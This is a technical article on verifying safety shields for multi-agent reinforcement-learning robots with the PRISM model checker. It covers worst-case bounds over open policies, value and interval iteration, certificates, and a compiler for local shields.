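# Verifying Multi-Agent Shields with Probabilistic Model Checkers When the Agents' Policies Are Left Open

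## Shields, agents and policies left open

A shield is a filter between an autonomous agent and its surroundings. At each step it gives the agent a set of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. Engineers mostly build shields for agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning), because such agents try bad actions while they learn and may keep choosing them afterwards. When several agents share a space, each may have its own shield, and engineers have to check that the shields work together. One way is to build a mathematical model of the agents, their shields and their surroundings, and analyze it with a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events. The model can leave open which of the permitted actions each agent chooses. The program then computes the lowest and highest probability that something goes wrong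 over all the ways the agents could choose.

### Two robots in a corridor

The smallest grid that shows the problem has three cells in a row, with robot A in the left cell, robot B in the right cell and nothing in the middle. At each step a robot may stay or move to a neighbouring cell. The floor is slippery, so a move fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the robot where it was. The two robots must never be in the same cell.

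The usual model for such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) define an MDP in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions and a transition function, which gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. In the corridor, a state is a pair of robot positions. Three of the nine pairs are unsafe, meaning that the specification forbids them, because they put both robots in the same cell.

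Each action in this MDP is a joint action, consisting of one individual action per robot. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2023) defines the transition function for several agents over joint actions. If A tries to move right and B stays, A reaches the middle with probability 0.9 and nothing changes with probability 0.1. If both try to move to the middle, they collide with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, only one arrives with probability 0.18, and neither moves with probability 0.01.

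The model grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a four-by-four grid, two robots have 256 possible combinations of positions, and three have 4,096. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) identify this growth as an obstacle to computing shields for many agents.

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Heck and colleagues allow it to be random and to depend on the past. Formally, it maps every finite path the system may have taken to a probability distribution over the available actions. Once every robot has a policy, no choice remains open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain and each event has a single probability.

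So far, a robot's policy could use both robots' positions. Real robots often see less. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models this case as an MDP with several agents, each of which receives only its own partial observations. An agent's policy can use only that agent's past observations and actions. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) considers robots on a grid that observe the cells within some radius R and a rough direction to their own target. With R = 0, robot A in the corridor cannot tell whether B has already moved into the middle cell.

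### What a shield does

A useful shield has to act early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Once opened, the inlet valve must stay open for three seconds, letting in up to two litres a second. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is still safe, but opening the valve then could fill the tank in three seconds if nobody draws water. Computing this limit requires a model of the tank, though a coarse one is enough. The shield does not restrict the agent where safety is not at stake.

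A shield can filter actions before or after the agent chooses. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces only unsafe choices with safe ones. Post-posed shielding works on a policy that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Preemptive shielding leaves the final decision to the agent, but the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that not every algorithm has a version that accepts one.

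Preemptive and post-posed shields are mathematically close. Heck and colleagues turn a post-posed shield into a preemptive one by collecting the choices it would leave unchanged, and turn a preemptive shield into a post-posed one by adding a rule for replacing all other choices. Yang and Yoshida use preemptive shields, which suit model checking well because the choices the shield returns are also the choices left open in the model.

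The simplest design for several agents is one central shield. In an example from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, two robots stand next to each other in a corridor, and the one on the right chooses to move left while the other stays. The central shield receives both choices together, detects that the pair (stay, left) would cause a collision and replaces it with (stay, stay), changing as few robots' actions as possible.

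A local shield, which a single agent runs using only that agent's observations, cannot do this because one robot's action does not fix the joint action. Whether A can safely move to the middle of the three-cell corridor depends on what B does at the same time. Of the four joint actions open to the robots at the start, three are safe: both stay, only A moves, or only B moves. A central shield can permit those three and forbid the fourth. Two local shields cannot, because if A is allowed to move right and B is allowed to move left, nothing prevents both moves at once. Each agent's set of allowed actions must be safe in combination with every action the other agents are allowed. In this example, that means letting one robot stay or move while the other may only stay, which rules out one of the three safe joint actions.

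*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes this loss as the general price of splitting a central shield into independent local permissions.

According to that 2026 paper, the local shields are in general strictly more conservative than the central one. Partial observation restricts them further. Suppose B has the choice and A may only stay. One step later, if A has R = 0, it cannot tell whether B is in the middle, so A's next set of allowed actions must be safe in both cases. This rules out moving right unless the two shields follow a timetable fixed in advance.

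### Shield failure and unsafe states

A shield failure occurs when these demands leave the shield with no action set that it can guarantee to be safe. Yang and Yoshida give this event a special output symbol so that a model checker can measure its probability separately from the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Either event can occur without the other.

Yang and Yoshida's tests include a case where a shield failed without causing harm. On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, two robots with R = 0 chose at random from the actions allowed by the more permissive of two shields. The shield failed with probability 0.325, but the robots never collided.

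A shield can allow too much risk even when it has an action to offer at every step, as a small single-agent example from Könighofer and colleagues shows. The agent makes four decisions. Action A is harmless, and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification tolerates a total risk of 0.1, so a policy may take B once. Suppose the shield permits any action after which the agent could still keep the remaining risk within the limit. B passes this test at every step, because the agent could always take A from then on. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that takes B all four times, and that agent reaches the bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 0.34. A wrong model can cause similar harm because, as Könighofer and colleagues stress, a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model behind it.

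Reporting only collisions would be misleading, because if the model ends a run at the first shield failure, a useless shield that fails immediately will record no collisions. A real system keeps running after the shield fails, so the designer needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking, landing or taking the safest action available.

### Why leave the policies open

An analyst could fix the robots' policies and get one probability for each event, but the result would hold only for those policies. A shield is meant to cover other policies too. Heck and colleagues call shielding policy-agnostic, and *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states that any policy under a classical shield is safe.

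There are practical reasons to leave the agents' policies open. While an agent is still learning, there is no final policy to examine, and Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields to keep the system correct however quickly learning converges. Operators may also retrain an agent after deployment, which would make an analysis of the old policy obsolete. The policy may be a large neural network that nobody can interpret; *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating existing policies as a black box. Some agents may be hostile or belong to somebody else. In one experiment by Könighofer and colleagues, a delivery drone shares its airspace with a second drone, which the model treats as actively trying to collide with it. The shield's guarantee then holds however the second drone flies, provided the rest of the model is right.

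Leaving the policies open makes the analysis pessimistic. The worst case covers all possible policies, so a high upper bound may come from one that nobody would deploy.

To leave a policy open, the modeller makes its choices nondeterministic, which means that the model assigns them no probabilities and the analysis must cover every way of making them. This is different from choosing uniformly at random. Suppose the robots in the corridor have no shields and each tosses a fair coin to decide whether to stay or move to the middle. Both choose to move with probability 0.25, so they collide in the first step with probability 0.25 × 0.81, or about 0.20. If the choices are nondeterministic instead, the collision probability ranges from 0 (at least one robot stays) to 0.81 (both move). The coin-tossing figure is therefore correct for robots that toss coins, but robots that strongly prefer the middle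 cell could collide about four times as often. With local shields under which A may only stay, both ends of the range drop to 0 for that step, whatever the robots' policies.

In practice the difference can depend on one keyword. The manual for PRISM, the model checker that Yang and Yoshida use, gives an example of two commands that apply in the same state. One leads to state 1 with probability 0.1 and to state 2 with probability 0.9; the other always leads to state 3. If the file begins with the keyword for a Markov chain, PRISM picks between the commands uniformly at random, and the three states get probabilities 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. With the keyword for an MDP, the commands remain separate choices, and the probability of moving to state 3 can be anything from 0 to 1. Answering Deshpande's question on the PRISM forum, *How to determine if a system is DTMC or MDP* (2009), Gethin Norman, one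 of PRISM's developers, explained that an MDP has no unique probability of satisfying a property, so the user has to ask for the minimum or the maximum.

### Model checkers, PRISM and the first shields

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for formally verifying systems that involve chance. The user describes the system as a model and states a property in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time, and an algorithm checks the model against the property. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) dates the earliest work to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct and found this hard to do by hand for concurrent processes. Researchers in the field have long left some choices open in their models. Analysts of security protocols, for example, use nondeterministic choices to represent whatever an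 attacker might do.

Parker lists exhaustive analysis as a strength of the method, particularly for models that mix chance with nondeterministic choices, where rare combinations are easy to miss. Simulation takes less computation because it estimates probabilities from sample runs, but it needs a rule for how the agents choose before it can generate a run. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that simulation works best on models with no nondeterminism.

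PRISM is one of the established tools, alongside Storm and the Modest toolset. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024) say in *PRISM*, a talk for an award the tool had won, that its development began at the University of Birmingham in 1998 and that the first public release followed in 2001. PRISM has supported MDPs from the start. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2001), in *PRISM*, list them among the three kinds of model it supports. The software is free and open source, and its developers released the current version, PRISM 4.11, on 9 October 2026.

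Shields are more recent, and researchers first proposed them for reactive systems, such as controllers that respond continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in a paper that circulated in 2017 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended the approach to several learning agents, using either central shields or "factored" shields that each monitor part of the joint state. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a central shield into local ones in 2022. Yang and Yoshida built on that work in 2026 with a way to generate local shields with memory for agents that cannot communicate. They also provide a link to PRISM that leaves the agents' policies nondeterministic and returns lower and upper bounds on shield failure and on reaching an unsafe state.

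## How the model checker computes the lower and upper bounds

PRISM computes its bounds on a single MDP, whose states must include everything that affects what can happen next. If the shields have memory, each state must record the current state of every shield as well as the robots' positions. For example, in the three-cell corridor with R = 0, robot A observes the same thing at every step, but a shield that follows a timetable may forbid a move at the first step and permit it at the third.

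### One model for robots and shields

Yang and Yoshida represent each local shield as a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that updates its state and produces an output each time it receives an input. The input is the agent's observation, and the output is either a set of permitted actions or the failure symbol.

The product of the environment and the shields is an MDP whose states are tuples (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the internal state of agent i's shield. At each step, each shield receives its agent's observation, moves to its next internal state qᵢ′ and outputs a set Uᵢ of permitted actions. If any shield outputs the failure symbol instead, the product enters a state that the modeller labels "fail". Otherwise, every joint action in U₁ × … × Uₙ becomes one nondeterministic choice. Under joint action a, the product moves to (s′, q₁′, …, qₙ′) with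 the environment model's probability of moving from s to s′. The modeller labels a product state "unsafe" if its environment state breaks the specification.

At the start of the corridor, if A may only stay and B may stay or move left, the product has two choices, (stay, stay) and (stay, left). Either choice advances both shields' memories by one step, even if B slips.

Memory makes the model larger because the number of position combinations is multiplied by the number of internal states in each shield. If three robots on a four-by-four grid each have a shield with ten internal states, their 4,096 combinations of positions become up to 4,096,000 product states, although the checker only needs the ones the team can reach from the start.

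### A model with three permitted actions

Suppose that in some state s0 robot A's shield allows three actions and robot B's shield allows one, which makes three joint actions. Joint action a leads to the goal with probability 0.90, to a shield failure with probability 0.08 and to an unsafe state with probability 0.02. Joint action b leads to the goal with probability 0.85 and to a shield failure with probability 0.15. Under c the team stays in s0. In PRISM's language the model looks like this:

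```
mdp

module team
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0: s0, 1: goal, 2: shield failure, 3: unsafe
  [a] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=2) + 0.02:(s'=3);
  [b] s=0 -> 0.85:(s'=1) + 0.15:(s'=2);
  [c] s=0 -> true;
  []  s>0 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal"   = s=1;
label "fail"   = s=2;
label "unsafe" = s=3;
```

Each command has an optional action name in square brackets, a condition on the current state and, after the arrow, the possible updates with their probabilities. "True" after the arrow means that nothing changes. The three commands for s = 0 are the nondeterministic choices. A full model would also have modules for the robots' positions and the shields' memories. Commands with the same action name in different modules would take effect together.

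A modeller can easily underestimate the probability of shield failure by writing no command for a state in which the shield permits nothing. PRISM treats such a state as a deadlock and by default adds a loop, with a warning in the log, so the run stays there forever in a state not labelled "fail". To avoid this, the modeller should either send the run to a labelled state, as above, or include PRISM's built-in label "deadlock" in the query.

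Four queries give the bounds:

```
Pmin=? [ F "fail" ]
Pmax=? [ F "fail" ]
Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]
Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]
```

According to *Property Specification*, a chapter of PRISM's manual, `Pmin` and `Pmax` return the minimum and maximum probability over all schedulers, which are the possible ways of resolving the nondeterminism. An engineer with a fixed requirement can instead write `P<=0.1 [ F "fail" ]`, where `F` means "eventually". This property is true only if the failure probability is at most 0.1 under every scheduler. By default, PRISM gives the result for the initial state. If the robots may start in several places, `filter(max, Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ], "init")` returns the highest probability among those initial states.

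In this model a run ends at the first shield failure. A designer who has chosen a fallback can add its behaviour after that point. F "unsafe" then also covers collisions during the fallback. The query Pmax=? [ !"fail" U "unsafe" ], where ! means "not" and U means "until", covers only collisions before any failure.

### The Bellman equations

Let T be the set of target states, for example all states labelled "fail", and let x(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching T from s. These values satisfy the Bellman equations:

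x(s) = 1, if s is in T

x(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), otherwise

The sum runs over all next states s′, and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under joint action a. The equations for the lowest probability use "min" instead of "max".

The equations can have several solutions. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, stress that the probabilities are the least solution and that setting every value to 1 always gives another. In the example, the values are 1 in the failure state and 0 in the goal and unsafe states, which the team can never leave. The equation for the maximum at s0 is therefore

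x(s0) = max { 0.08, 0.15, x(s0) }

where the three entries belong to a, b and c. Every number from 0.15 to 1 solves it, because waiting in s0 preserves whatever value s0 already has. The least solution is 0.15, so Pmax(fail) = 0.15. For the minimum, x(s0) = min { 0.08, 0.15, x(s0) } holds for every number from 0 to 0.08, and the least solution is 0.

The same calculation for the other events gives Pmax(unsafe) = 0.02 and Pmax(fail or unsafe) = 0.15. Listing the three schedulers that always make the same choice in s0 makes it clear where these numbers come from:

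| Choice in s0 | Goal | Fail | Unsafe | Fail or unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Always b | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Always c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two separate maxima would give 0.17, but no scheduler reaches that. The maximum for failure requires b, which never leads to an unsafe state, and the maximum for unsafe states requires a, which fails less often. The sum is still a valid but loose upper bound on the combined risk. An analyst who wants the risk of either event should query it directly, with F ("fail" | "unsafe").

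Every minimum, including Pmin(goal), is 0 because the team can wait for ever. A lower bound of 0 on failure therefore means little here, since the team avoids failure by doing nothing. If the shields did not allow c, the minimum would rise to 0.08 for failure and 0.85 for the goal. A positive minimum for failure is serious because even ideal agents would encounter a shield failure at least that often, and no training could lower the rate below that minimum.

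### Why simple schedulers are enough

The table lists only three schedulers, but the bounds also cover policies that are random, depend on the past or keep changing as an agent learns. A memoryless deterministic scheduler picks one fixed joint action in each state of the product. The bounds cover the other policies because one such scheduler attains the minimum probability, over all schedulers, of ever reaching a set of states, and another attains the maximum.

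To see why, let xₙ(s) be the highest probability of reaching T from s within n steps. With no steps left, it is 1 in T and 0 elsewhere. With n + 1 steps left in a state s outside T, any scheduler chooses a random mixture of the permitted joint actions and moves to a next state s′ with n steps left. Its probability of reaching T from there is at most xₙ(s′), whatever happened earlier, because the product's probabilities depend only on the current state and the joint action. The mixture's value is a weighted average of the single actions' values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The scheduler's probability is therefore at most the largest value of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₙ(s′) over the permitted joint actions, which is xₙ₊₁(s). As n grows, xₙ rises towards the least solution of the Bellman equations, which no scheduler can exceed. The argument for the minimum is the same with the smallest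 value in place of the largest.

A simple scheduler also has to reach the bound. For the minimum, it can choose any minimising action in each state. For the maximum, it has to choose a maximising action that also makes progress towards the target. In the example, b and c both have the value 0.15 in the equation for failure, but a team that always chooses c never fails, so the scheduler has to choose b.

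The argument works only because the state includes the shields' memories. It need not include the agents' memories, because these affect a run only through the actions the agents choose. A neural network with a long memory, a learning algorithm that changes after every run and two robots with a secret agreement all stay within the bounds if they choose only permitted actions. The maximum also covers schedulers that use the whole global state. No team of robots with partial views could follow these schedulers, so the maximum can be higher than anything the real team could cause.

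Simple schedulers are no longer enough once a query combines several requirements. Suppose the analyst wants to exclude lazy policies and consider only those that reach the goal with probability at least 0.88. PRISM accepts such a question as a multi-objective query:

```
multi(Pmax=? [ F "fail" ], P>=0.88 [ F "goal" ])
```

Of the three schedulers in the table, only "always a" meets the requirement, with a failure probability of 0.08. A team that chooses a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4 also meets it, since 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.88, and fails with probability 0.108. This is the true maximum failure probability under the requirement, and only a random choice reaches it.

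Time limits are another exception. If the event has to happen within 100 steps, the worst action may depend on how many steps remain, so the scheduler has to count them.

### Exporting the worst case

A maximum of 0.15 gives the designer no hint about what to repair. PRISM can also produce a scheduler that attains the maximum, which it calls an optimal strategy. For a query about failure, "optimal" means worst for the designer. The command for the example is

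```
prism team.prism -pf 'Pmax=? [ F "fail" ]' -exportstrat stdout
```

and the exported list pairs s = 0 with action b. PRISM's *Strategies*, another chapter of the manual, describes further formats. The user can export the strategy as a graph, step through it in the simulator or export the model that remains once the strategy has made all the choices. In its default form, that model is a Markov chain, which the user can load back into PRISM to ask what else happens in the worst case. Here the answer would be that the team reaches the goal with probability 0.85 and never an unsafe state.

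In a real product, each state in the list shows the robots' positions and the shields' memories. The designer can follow the strategy to the states just before the failure and look at the observations the shields received on the way. The fault may be in the shield, for example if its memory merges two situations that need different actions, or in the model, for example if a transition is wrong or a label is missing. The strategy may also rely on a robot reacting to something outside its view, in which case the failure might not occur in practice.

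The repair often moves the risk elsewhere. If the designer forbids b in the example, the maximum probability of failure falls from 0.15 to 0.08, but the team can then reach the goal only through a, which carries a 0.02 risk of an unsafe state. Forbidding a instead removes the risk of an unsafe state but leaves the maximum probability of failure at 0.15.

When an unsafe state should be impossible, PRISM can check the non-probabilistic property A [ G !"unsafe" ], which is true if no path reaches an unsafe state. If the property is false, PRISM returns a path that reaches one, and that single path is often enough to find the fault.

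### Exact zeros and approximate values

The arithmetic so far has been exact, but model checkers mostly calculate with rounded numbers and stop before they reach the final value. Probabilities of zero are an important exception, because a checker can find them from the model's graph without numerical calculation.

To find the states whose maximum probability of reaching T is 0, the checker starts with the set T and keeps adding states in which at least one action has some chance of leading into the set, until there are none left to add. No path leads from the remaining states to T, so their maximum is exactly 0. For the minimum, the checker does the same but adds a state only if every action there has some chance of leading into the set. The remaining states have a minimum of exactly 0 because a scheduler can avoid T from them forever. In the example, s0 remains because c always leads back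 to it.

This search takes a finite number of steps, and the sizes of the positive probabilities don't affect it. PRISM runs such searches before its numerical methods, unless the user switches them off. Rounding can still cause an error before the search starts. If a model file defines a tiny probability as 1 minus 0.99999999999999999, ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds the second number to 1, and the transition disappears from the graph.

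For values strictly between 0 and 1, the usual method is value iteration, which computes the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … from the previous argument. Each sweep updates every state from the values of its successors. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) attributes the method's popularity to its speed and its ability to handle large models. In the three-action example, value iteration reaches 0.15 in one sweep. With a time limit of 100 steps, it needs exactly 100 sweeps, and the only errors are from rounding. Without a time limit, the values may keep rising forever, so the program needs a rule for when to stop.

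The common rule is to stop when two successive sweeps give nearly the same values. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, recall that this rule is unsound because the reported value can be arbitrarily far from the true one, however small the threshold. The values can change little between sweeps because the calculation is converging slowly.

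Suppose two robots are holding their positions. In each step, they drift into an unsafe state with probability 10⁻⁷, lock safely in place with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise stay as they are. The two endings are equally likely and one must eventually occur, so the true probability of reaching the unsafe state is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0, and its first sweep gives 10⁻⁷. If the program stops when the absolute change is below 10⁻⁶, it stops after that sweep and reports 10⁻⁷, which is one five-millionth of the true value.

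By default, according to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, PRISM currently uses value iteration with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and a relative test, which divides the change by the value itself. It also stops with an error after 10,000 sweeps. These defaults prevent a wrong answer here, because after 10,000 sweeps the value is about 0.001 and still changes by about one part in 10,000 per sweep, so the user gets the error instead. If the user then raises the limit far enough, PRISM returns a wrong answer without an error, because the relative change falls below 10⁻⁶ after about 912,000 sweeps, when the value has reached only 0.083.

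| Method for the holding robots | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute test, threshold 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000001 after one sweep |
| Value iteration, PRISM's defaults | Error after 10,000 sweeps |
| Value iteration, relative test, limit raised | About 0.083 after about 912,000 sweeps |
| Interval iteration until the gap is 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 to within 10⁻⁶ after about 69 million sweeps |
| Exact solution of the equation | 0.5 |

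It is less clear how often premature stopping matters in practice. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that value iteration converges fast enough to meet the intended accuracy on most case studies, while *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) points out that premature stopping also affects practical benchmarks. It seems likely to affect shielded teams, since a cautious shield makes robots wait and the dangerous events are rare.

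### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration replaces the doubtful stopping rule with a reliable one. It runs value iteration twice, once from below, starting at 0, and once from above, starting at 1. In both runs, target states stay at 1 and states that cannot reach the target stay at 0. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program stops when the gap between them is small enough, and the error is no larger than that gap. For the holding robots, the lower value rises towards 0.5 and the upper value falls towards it.

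Waiting can also keep the bounds from meeting. In the three-action example, the lower value for failure reaches 0.15, but the upper value stays at 1 because c lets s0 keep its current value. The cause is an end component, a set of states where the team can stay forever under some choice of actions. Kohlen and colleagues describe how to remove such components before computing the bounds. For a maximum, the program merges each component into one state and deletes the loop, which leaves a and b in the example and brings the upper value down to 0.15. For a minimum, the program can set the whole component to 0 if the component does not contain the target, since a scheduler can stay there and never reach it.

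Kohlen and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of sweeps. The limit depends on the smallest transition probability and on how many steps a run may need to reach a final state. For the holding robots, it is about 138 million sweeps for a gap of 10⁻⁶, twice what the calculation needs. With PRISM's default limit of 10,000 sweeps, interval iteration would end in an error here too.

Baier, Klein and colleagues developed interval iteration further for MDPs in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), and PRISM added it in version 4.4 the same year. Users still have to select it with the `-ii` switch.

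Faster sound methods exist. *Sound Value Iteration* also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided. This helps much with the holding robots because the odds are the same at every step. After one step, the decided runs have a total probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and unsafe runs account for half of it, which already suggests that the probability of an unsafe outcome is 0.5. *Optimistic Value Iteration* runs ordinary value iteration first, guesses an upper bound from the result and tests the guess. It may need many attempts on difficult models.

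Another method, policy iteration, does not iterate towards a limit. It starts with some simple scheduler, computes its probabilities and checks whether another action would improve the probability in any state. In the three-action example it might start with a, find that b raises the failure probability from 0.08 to 0.15, switch to b and stop. As *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) explains, the result is exact if the program uses exact arithmetic for both the calculation and the check. For the holding robots, the program would solve x = (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷)x + 10⁻⁷ and get 0.5 immediately. Exact arithmetic may not be feasible for a large model, because it stores numbers as fractions of whole numbers, and these can grow very long. PRISM introduced exact model checking as an experimental feature in version 4.3, in 2015.

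### Rounding errors, certificates and verified programs

Interval iteration can still have rounding errors. Standard floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, and rounding to the nearest one can push a lower bound slightly above the true value. The error is usually tiny, but it can change a yes-or-no answer. If the requirement is P<=0.15 [ F "fail" ] and the true maximum is exactly 0.15, an error in the last digit is enough to change the answer from "true" to "false". Safe rounding prevents such errors in the bounds by always rounding the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up.

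Programs can also contain mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues mention a published description of a sound algorithm with a subtle omission that affected one of 78 benchmark models, and a model checker whose interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. They therefore proved an implementation correct using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The proof extends from the theory of MDPs down to low-level code with safe rounding. It guarantees that the true probability lies between the two numbers the code returns. It does not guarantee that the rounded numbers will converge, but they always did in tests on 49 benchmark instances with one million to 100 million states, and the code ran about as fast as unverified versions.

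Chatterjee and colleagues leave the model checker unverified and have it produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on a maximum, the certificate is a list of values, one for each state. The simpler program applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equations once and checks that no value increases. If the list passes, each value is at least as large as the least solution's value for that state, so it is a valid upper bound.

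For failure in the three-action example, the certificate assigns 0.15 to s0, 1 to the failure state and 0 to the other two states. The right-hand side for s0 is max { 0.08, 0.15, 0.15 } = 0.15, so the certificate passes. A claimed bound of 0.14 would fail because action b alone gives 0.15. The check also rules out the false result for the holding robots, since inserting 10⁻⁷ gives a right-hand side of nearly 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is larger. A value of 0.083 also fails, but by such a small margin that the checker needs exact arithmetic.

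Lower bounds on a maximum are harder to certify. If the checker only confirmed that no value decreases, it would accept the claim that the team fails with probability 1, since c preserves any value. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore give each state a number that bounds its distance from the target, here the failure state, counting only actions that support the claimed value. For a claim of 1, the only such action is c, which never reaches the failure state, so the checker rejects the claim. For a claim of 0.15, b supports the value and can reach the failure state in one step. A safety claim mostly needs an upper bound on the worst case, which is easier to certify.

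Chatterjee and colleagues built the method into Storm, which also reads models in PRISM's language, and proved the separate certificate checker correct in Isabelle/HOL. In their tests, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration together solved and certified 396 of 447 instances. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but runs usually timed out above ten million. The 4,096,000-state product from the beginning of this section would be near the upper end of that range.

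*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that another type, the Farkas certificate, certifies only the probability in the initial state and only for a fixed bound, whereas the list of values covers every state. A Farkas certificate would be enough for a requirement such as "at most 0.01 from the start".

Certificates let developers keep improving the fast program without repeating a proof, while a verified program needs no extra file or second check. Both methods depend on unverified steps. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the translation from the model file to the MDP, and Kohlen and colleagues rely on the surrounding tool to read the model and remove end components. Neither method can detect that the modeller forgot to label a shield failure.

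### What a printed 0.000000 can mean

If the model checker reports a maximum probability of 0.000000 for reaching an unsafe state, there may be no path to one, or the probability may be positive but below 0.0000005, which rounds to zero at six decimal places. The true probability may also be much larger, as with the holding robots under the absolute test, where it is 0.5. Even if the zero is correct for the model, it may be useless because of a wrong label or an unnoticed deadlock.

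If the property A [ G !"unsafe" ] is true, the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state is exactly 0, regardless of the stopping rule or rounding. If it is false, the probability is positive for some scheduler, and the analyst can use interval iteration or exact arithmetic to find out how large it is. Removing the shields and running the same query again can help catch modelling errors. If the maximum is still 0 even though the robots can clearly collide, something is wrong with the model or its labels.

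Yang and Yoshida report 0.000000 for the lower and upper bounds on both shield failure and unsafe states in a small case with two blind robots. The shields there follow a plan of only three steps, so the slow convergence that caused the error in the iteration above cannot occur. A graph search could confirm that the values are exactly zero.

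## The Oxford study of local shields for agents that cannot communicate

A product model for PRISM needs a local shield for each agent, and writing compatible shields by hand is error-prone. Yang and Yoshida, of the University of Oxford, wrote a compiler that generates these shields. The designer describes safe behaviour once for the whole team, and the compiler produces each agent's shield as a Mealy machine and passes the shielded model to PRISM. Their peer-reviewed paper appeared on 7 April 2026, and they presented it at PLACES 2026, a workshop on programming languages for concurrent systems.

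The agents in the paper cannot communicate while they run. They can coordinate only because the compiler built their shields from the same description and because all agents move in step.

### A language for safe behaviour

The designer writes a "shield process", a short program about the state of the whole team. Its grammar is

P ::= idle | fail | Sh.P | P₁ ∥g P₂ | μX.P | X

Here Sh and g are sets of environment states. The process Sh.P requires the next state to be in Sh and then continues as P, so Sh₁.Sh₂.idle is a two-step plan. The guarded choice P₁ ∥g P₂ behaves as P₁ if the current state is in g and as P₂ otherwise. The recursive process μX.P is named X, and an X inside P starts it again. The word idle marks a successful end, and fail marks an unsuccessful one.

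In the three-cell corridor, for example, the designer may want the robots to take turns in the middle. If Home is the state with A on the left and B on the right, and MidA and MidB are the states in which only A or only B has moved to the middle, the process is

μX.(MidA.Home.MidB.Home.X)

Two robots that see nothing can follow this process by counting steps in cycles of four.

Besides the process, the compiler needs the joint actions that can lead from one state to another, the observations each agent may receive in each state, and the team's possible starting states. It doesn't need probabilities, which matter only when PRISM later analyses the product. Yang and Yoshida use robots on a grid as their example, but they expect the method to work wherever the safety condition depends only on the state and a finite counter.

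### From the process to a global machine

The compiler first turns the process into an automaton. Each state of the automaton is the part of the process that remains, so after the first step of Sh₁.Sh₂.idle the automaton is in the state Sh₂.idle. If the team enters a state outside the required set, the automaton moves to fail and stays there.

The next step is to construct a Mealy machine for the whole team. A Mealy machine is a tuple (Q, q₀, Σ_I, Σ_O, δ, λ), where Q is a finite set of states, q₀ is the initial state, Σ_I is the set of inputs and Σ_O is the set of outputs. If the machine receives input x in state q, it outputs λ(q, x) and moves to state δ(q, x).

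Shield designers have used the same device with different inputs and outputs. The central shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues takes the joint action that the agents have already chosen and outputs a corrected one. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) use a shield that outputs a list of safe actions instead. The agent needs this list before it acts, but the shield's input includes the agent's action, so they require the output to be the same for every input. Yang and Yoshida don't need this requirement because their shield takes the current state as its input. It outputs a set of permitted actions for each agent, or the failure symbol ⊥.

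A state of this global machine is a pair: the set of environment states the team may be in, and the current state of the automaton. To compute the output for a transition, the compiler looks for joint actions that work in every possible current state. If C is the set of possible current states that satisfy the guard and N is the required next set, the safe joint actions are

Â = ⋂ over s in C of { a : a can lead from s into N }

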